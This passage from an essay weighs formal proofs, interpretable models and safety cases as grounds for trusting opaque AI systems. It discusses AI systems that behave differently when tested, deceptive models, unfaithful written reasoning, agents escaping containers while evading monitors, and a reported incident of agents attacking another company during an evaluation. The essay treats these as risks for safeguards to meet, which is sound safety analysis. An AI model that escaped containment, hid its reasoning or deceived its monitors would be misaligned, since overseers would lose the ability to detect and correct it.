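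This is a strong argument against requiring explanations everywhere, but London's remedy doesn't suit every AI system. He wants regulators to approve systems for particular tasks after trials against standard care, as they approve drugs for particular conditions. That could work for a system that looks for disease in retinal scans, but a general-purpose agent has no fixed list of tasks to test. Some AI systems can also detect when they are being tested. If a system may behave differently outside the test, a good result is weaker evidence about it than about a drug like aspirin, which acts the same way whether or not it is in a trial.

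In "Against Interpretability" (2020), Maya Krishnan similarly argues that the concept of interpretability is unclear and that people usually want it for some further purpose, which they may be able to achieve in other ways. To find out whether a system discriminates, for example, people can compare its results for different groups and examine its training data. Her approach, which the pump example above follows, is sound but works less well for purposes that nobody can state in advance. Comparing results for men and women will not reveal that a system treats left-handed people badly.

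### Trusting a reliable process

In *Grounds for trust*, the philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defend opaque computation using reliabilism, the view that people are justified in believing something if a reliable process led them to it, whether or not they can explain the process. On their version, which they call computational reliabilism, a scientist may believe a simulation's results if the simulation gives trustworthy results most of the time.

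They name four sources of evidence for this. The first combines verification, which checks that the program correctly solves the mathematical model, and validation, which compares the results with the world. The second is robustness analysis, which looks for results that several different models share. The third is a record of past successes and failures, and the fourth is expert knowledge, which they consider rather weak on its own.

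In Durán and Formanek's theory, a machine-checked proof counts as verification, which is only half of one source of reliability (verification and validation). The theory therefore supports the conclusion that people can trust a system they cannot follow, but not the premise that a proof alone makes the system safe enough.

Their example of robustness shows what can go wrong with the other sources. Researchers compared two simulations of an influenza epidemic in Italy. One modelled individual people, and the other modelled the populations of small areas and movement between them. Agreement between such different models suggests that a result does not come from a quirk in either. But both simulations started from the same conditions, so their agreement could not reveal a mistake in those conditions.

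Many reliabilists hold that a person can know something through a reliable process without having any evidence that the process is reliable. Durán and Formanek argue that a scientist who relies on a verification procedure should also have reasons to think it works. Results from a simulation with a faulty random-number generator may be worthless even if the rest of the program is correct. They admit that they cannot say where this chain of reasons ends, which is fair, since people who check proofs also end up trusting some hardware and rules of logic.

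A more serious difficulty is that a process is reliable only under certain conditions. Durán and Formanek borrow the philosopher Alvin Goldman's comparison to a reliable espresso machine, which will probably make a good cup tomorrow if it makes one today. If someone moves the machine to a town with very hard water, its record is a poor guide to how it will perform there, and it helps to know what hard water does to a boiler. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Thomas Grote similarly argues that opacity in medicine is a problem when it could stop a system from working in new settings or makes it harder for doctors and machines to reach good decisions together. This criterion is more useful than always requiring an explanation or never requiring one.

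### Models simple enough to read

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that decisions about bail or medical treatment should use models that people can understand from the start, not opaque models, with or without explanations added afterwards. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) criticizes reviews of the field for repeatedly confusing the use of understandable models with explaining a black box.

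Rudin objects to explaining black-box models after the fact partly because such explanations must sometimes be wrong. If a simple explanation matched the model in every case, people could use the explanation instead. If it agrees with the model only 90% of the time, users don't know which 10% of cases to distrust.

Rudin's main example is COMPAS, a commercial tool that American courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple model to imitate COMPAS. That model used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race too. Rudin replies that a model can copy another's predictions while calculating them differently, and that COMPAS may have used only age and criminal history, which are correlated with race.

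According to Rudin, the following rule is as accurate as COMPAS. It predicts that a person will be arrested within two years if any of these is true:

- The person is a man aged 18 to 20.
- The person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences.
- The person has more than three previous offences.

COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information. If clerks mistype 1% of entries at random, the chance of at least one error in 130 entries is 1 − 0.99¹³⁰, or about 73%, compared with about 3% for the three entries in the simple rule. A judge can also see at once that the simple rule ignores how serious the current crime is. COMPAS ignores it too, but Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this.

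The rule came from CORELS (Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists), a program that also proves that no other list of the permitted kind scores better by the program's own measure. For small problems, Rudin's approach therefore offers both proof and understanding.

She denies that people generally have to give up accuracy to get interpretability. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different learning methods differed in accuracy by at most 1% on the same data. Her team made larger gains because they could read the models and so found faults in the data and false assumptions about where it came from. This is good evidence that understanding helps people find problems they weren't looking for.

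Much of Rudin's evidence comes from data with a few meaningful columns, such as age and number of offences, which the text of a legal question lacks. She wrote in 2018 that she had not yet encountered a high-stakes application that required a black box, but nobody has since built an interpretable model that writes software or answers open questions as well as the leading language models. For these tasks, people currently have to choose between an opaque system and a much less capable one.

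Her claim that explanations must be wrong is also too strong. An explanation can omit details without being wrong if they don't affect the property in question. For example, a paragraph can correctly explain why the bitonic sorter sorts without mentioning every comparator. The compact proofs of small networks also used incomplete explanations, and still provided guarantees by bounding the effect of whatever the explanations omitted.

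A readable model can still mislead people. The rule above predicts arrests, which depend on where the police patrol as well as on who commits crimes, and its three conditions don't show the difference between arrests and crimes. London warns that people who can read a model may mistake its associations for causes and use it for decisions it doesn't suit.

### Interpretability by the same standard

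If gaps in a specification count against a proof, gaps in an explanation must also count against interpretability. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, used to think that only interpretability could give people very reliable protection against a deceptive AI system. The argument is that such a system can tell people whatever they want to hear, but faking its internal calculations would be much harder.

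Nanda argued in 2025 that people apply an unequal standard when they point to real weaknesses in tests of behaviour but assume that interpretability has none as deep. Networks represent more concepts than they have units, so the concepts overlap, and the tools that try to separate them make errors. He tentatively defines high reliability as a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe, and he expects neither approach to reach it against AI far more capable than people.

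Suppose behavioural tests miss one deceptive system in five, and each interpretability tool catches only half of those that everything else has missed. Eight such tools would be needed to bring the share missed below one in a thousand, since 0.2 × 0.5⁸ is about 0.0008. Tools that share a weakness would miss more.

In 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku got from a prompt to an answer, using a more readable substitute for parts of the network. They reported satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. In one example, the model added 36 and 59 by estimating the size of the answer along one path and working out the last digit along another. When asked how it had done the sum, the model wrote that it had carried the one, which was a less faithful account of the calculation than the tracing gave.

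Nanda's team found a case where explanation seemed unnecessary. They tried to detect harmful requests with sparse autoencoders, which split a network's internal numbers into features that people can often name. A simple classifier trained directly on those numbers did better, especially on unfamiliar kinds of request, even though it didn't explain how the network represented harmful requests.

In another 2025 experiment, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model with a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's internals and training data succeeded, using interpretability tools among other methods. The team without that access failed. This is encouraging, but the successful teams could also search the training data, so the result doesn't show how much interpretability achieved alone.

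In 2026, random tests refuted some of the guarantees about GPT-2 in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*. Advait Sarkar of Microsoft Research thinks that explanations may never catch up with the complexity of models, but that this matters less than it seems because even an incorrect explanation can be useful.

Whether an incorrect explanation is good enough depends on how people use it. If it suggests that a network has learned to deceive its testers, they can test this with an experiment, and a false lead wastes some of their time. If people deploy a dangerous system because an incomplete explanation contained no sign of deception, the harm could be enormous. Nanda's argument is a strong objection to the second use but has little bearing on the first. He still recommends interpretability as one source of evidence among several, partly because its mistakes may differ from those of other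 methods. He also allows that large numbers of AI researchers might change the situation in ways he cannot predict.

### Two pumps compared

A hospital might have to choose between a pump with a checked proof that nobody can follow and one with a simple program that its engineers understand but have never verified. The table shows which failures would be found in each pump before anyone was harmed.

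| Failure | Proved but not understood | Understood but not proved |
|---|---|---|
| A rare sequence of button presses allows a double dose | Revealed, because the proof covers every sequence | Easy to miss, because nobody thinks of that sequence |
| The hourly limit still allows a dangerous daily dose | Not revealed by the proof, though a doctor may see it in the specification | Likely to come up if someone asks what the pump does over a whole day |
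| The clock goes back an hour | Revealed if someone reads the list of assumptions and tests this one | Revealed if someone thinks of the clock, and engineers can then predict the overdose |
| A supplier hides code that gives extra doses on one date | Revealed, because no valid proof would exist | Revealed only if the engineers have examined all the code |
| A supplier hides code that withholds the drug on one date | Not revealed, because the specification sets no minimum | As in the previous case |
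| The engineers are wrong about how the program works | Makes no difference to the theorem | Hidden until a test or a patient exposes it |
| The drug is dangerous with another medicine, and nobody knows | Not revealed | Not revealed |

The proved pump is better when somebody has stated the relevant property, especially if the program came from an untrusted source. The understood pump is better when somebody needs to ask a new question about it, but engineers may feel they understand a program when they don't. The seL4 team understood its microkernel unusually well, and the proof still exposed 144 defects in the C code.

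A hospital would do best to buy a pump that has both a simple program and a proof that the program is correct, which is practical for a program this small. The leading AI systems don't yet have simple programs or proofs of correctness.

### Safety cases

Some approaches to AI safety combine several kinds of incomplete evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes one of these, the safety case, which has a long history in safety-critical industries. A safety case is a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The UK AI Safety Institute's definition, which Anthropic adopted for its own safety case sketches in 2024, also requires the argument to be comprehensible. Anthropic thought that an AI system's real-world safety probably couldn't be mathematically guaranteed, and that the ideal result would be a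 limit on the probability of catastrophe.

A safety case can be comprehensible even if it includes a million-line proof that nobody has read, as long as readers understand the theorem, its assumptions and the reasons for trusting the checker. It can also cite tests of the system's behaviour and evidence about its internal workings, and readers can ask what happens if any one of these turns out to be wrong.

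Suppose a company wants to show that an AI agent will not break out of its container during training and cause damage. For that to happen, the agent has to try, the container has to fail and the monitors have to miss it. Tests and interpretability provide evidence about whether the agent will try, a proof and simulated attacks about the container, and trials with planted misbehaviour about the monitors. The probability that all three things go wrong can't be higher than the probability of the least likely one:

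P(tries, escapes and goes unnoticed) ≤ the smallest of the three probabilities.

If a proof shows that an agent cannot escape its container, and the proof's assumptions fail in at most 1% of training runs, the risk from escapes is at most 1%, whatever the agent's goals. This bound holds even if the failures are correlated, and calculating it doesn't require understanding the agent.

To claim a lower figure, the company needs to know how the failures are related. If the other two probabilities are 10% each, multiplying all three gives one in 10,000, but that figure is correct only if the failures are independent. An agent clever enough to escape may also be clever enough to deceive the monitor, or the same flaw may let it do both. Working out how protections could fail together is one of the best uses for people who understand the system. The calculation also leaves out harm the agent could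 cause through actions it is allowed to take.

OpenAI published guidelines for moving towards safety cases on 29 September 2026, two months after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes three parts: training models to behave as intended, containing them, and monitoring them. For example, OpenAI wants to keep records that nobody can alter and to pause a training run automatically when a monitor raises a serious alarm. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model practises tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a reward, so they exclude deployment. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it is hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power.

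The Indian Express and TheZvi both describe safeguards based mainly on tests, isolation and monitoring, and neither mentions formal proof. Containment is the obvious place to add formal proof, because a container's policy is much easier to specify than good behaviour.

TheZvi thought the plan would be a great improvement if OpenAI carried it out in full, but doubted that it would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worried about what he called "the enumeration pattern", presumably meaning that developers list the risks, answer each one and treat the list as complete. The replacement argument's fourth premise has the same weakness. One sensible response in the guidelines is to ask staff, before a run, to imagine that it has gone wrong and explain why. People who understand the system are likely to give better answers.

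By November, OpenAI had begun using safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) explains that the company now trains frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models try to break out of their containers. OpenAI also measures monitorability, or how reliably a monitor can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, which is easier when a model that intends to cheat writes that down.

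A model's written reasoning is a useful but imperfect substitute for understanding its internals. In a 2025 study by Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints that had influenced its answers only about a quarter of the time. Nanda thinks that models probably need to write down important steps when a task is at the limit of their ability, which would make the reasoning more informative for the hardest plans. But a more capable model has fewer tasks at its limit, so its written reasoning may be informative less often.

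On 30 November OpenAI's leaders went further and proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human abilities. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) reports their warning that even a system designed to follow human intentions could be hard to control if it far exceeded human understanding. Developers would have to show that they can reliably monitor a model's behaviour before building a more powerful one. The limits could rise as safeguards improve and people's abilities grow. Unlike the replacement argument, the plan treats a system's distance from human understanding as a risk that developers have to manage. It is only a proposal, and it suggests measuring progress by how well a model predicts text, which does not measure how well people understand the model.

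TheZvi also wants companies to treat it as an incident, and investigate, whenever an agent intends or attempts something forbidden, even if safeguards stop it or it decides against going ahead. A log of blocked connections can reveal a failed attempt, and a formally verified container can ensure that the attempt fails. But a plan the agent considered and dropped does not appear in the log. Finding it requires written reasoning that accurately reflects the agent's thinking, or a reliable way to read the network itself.
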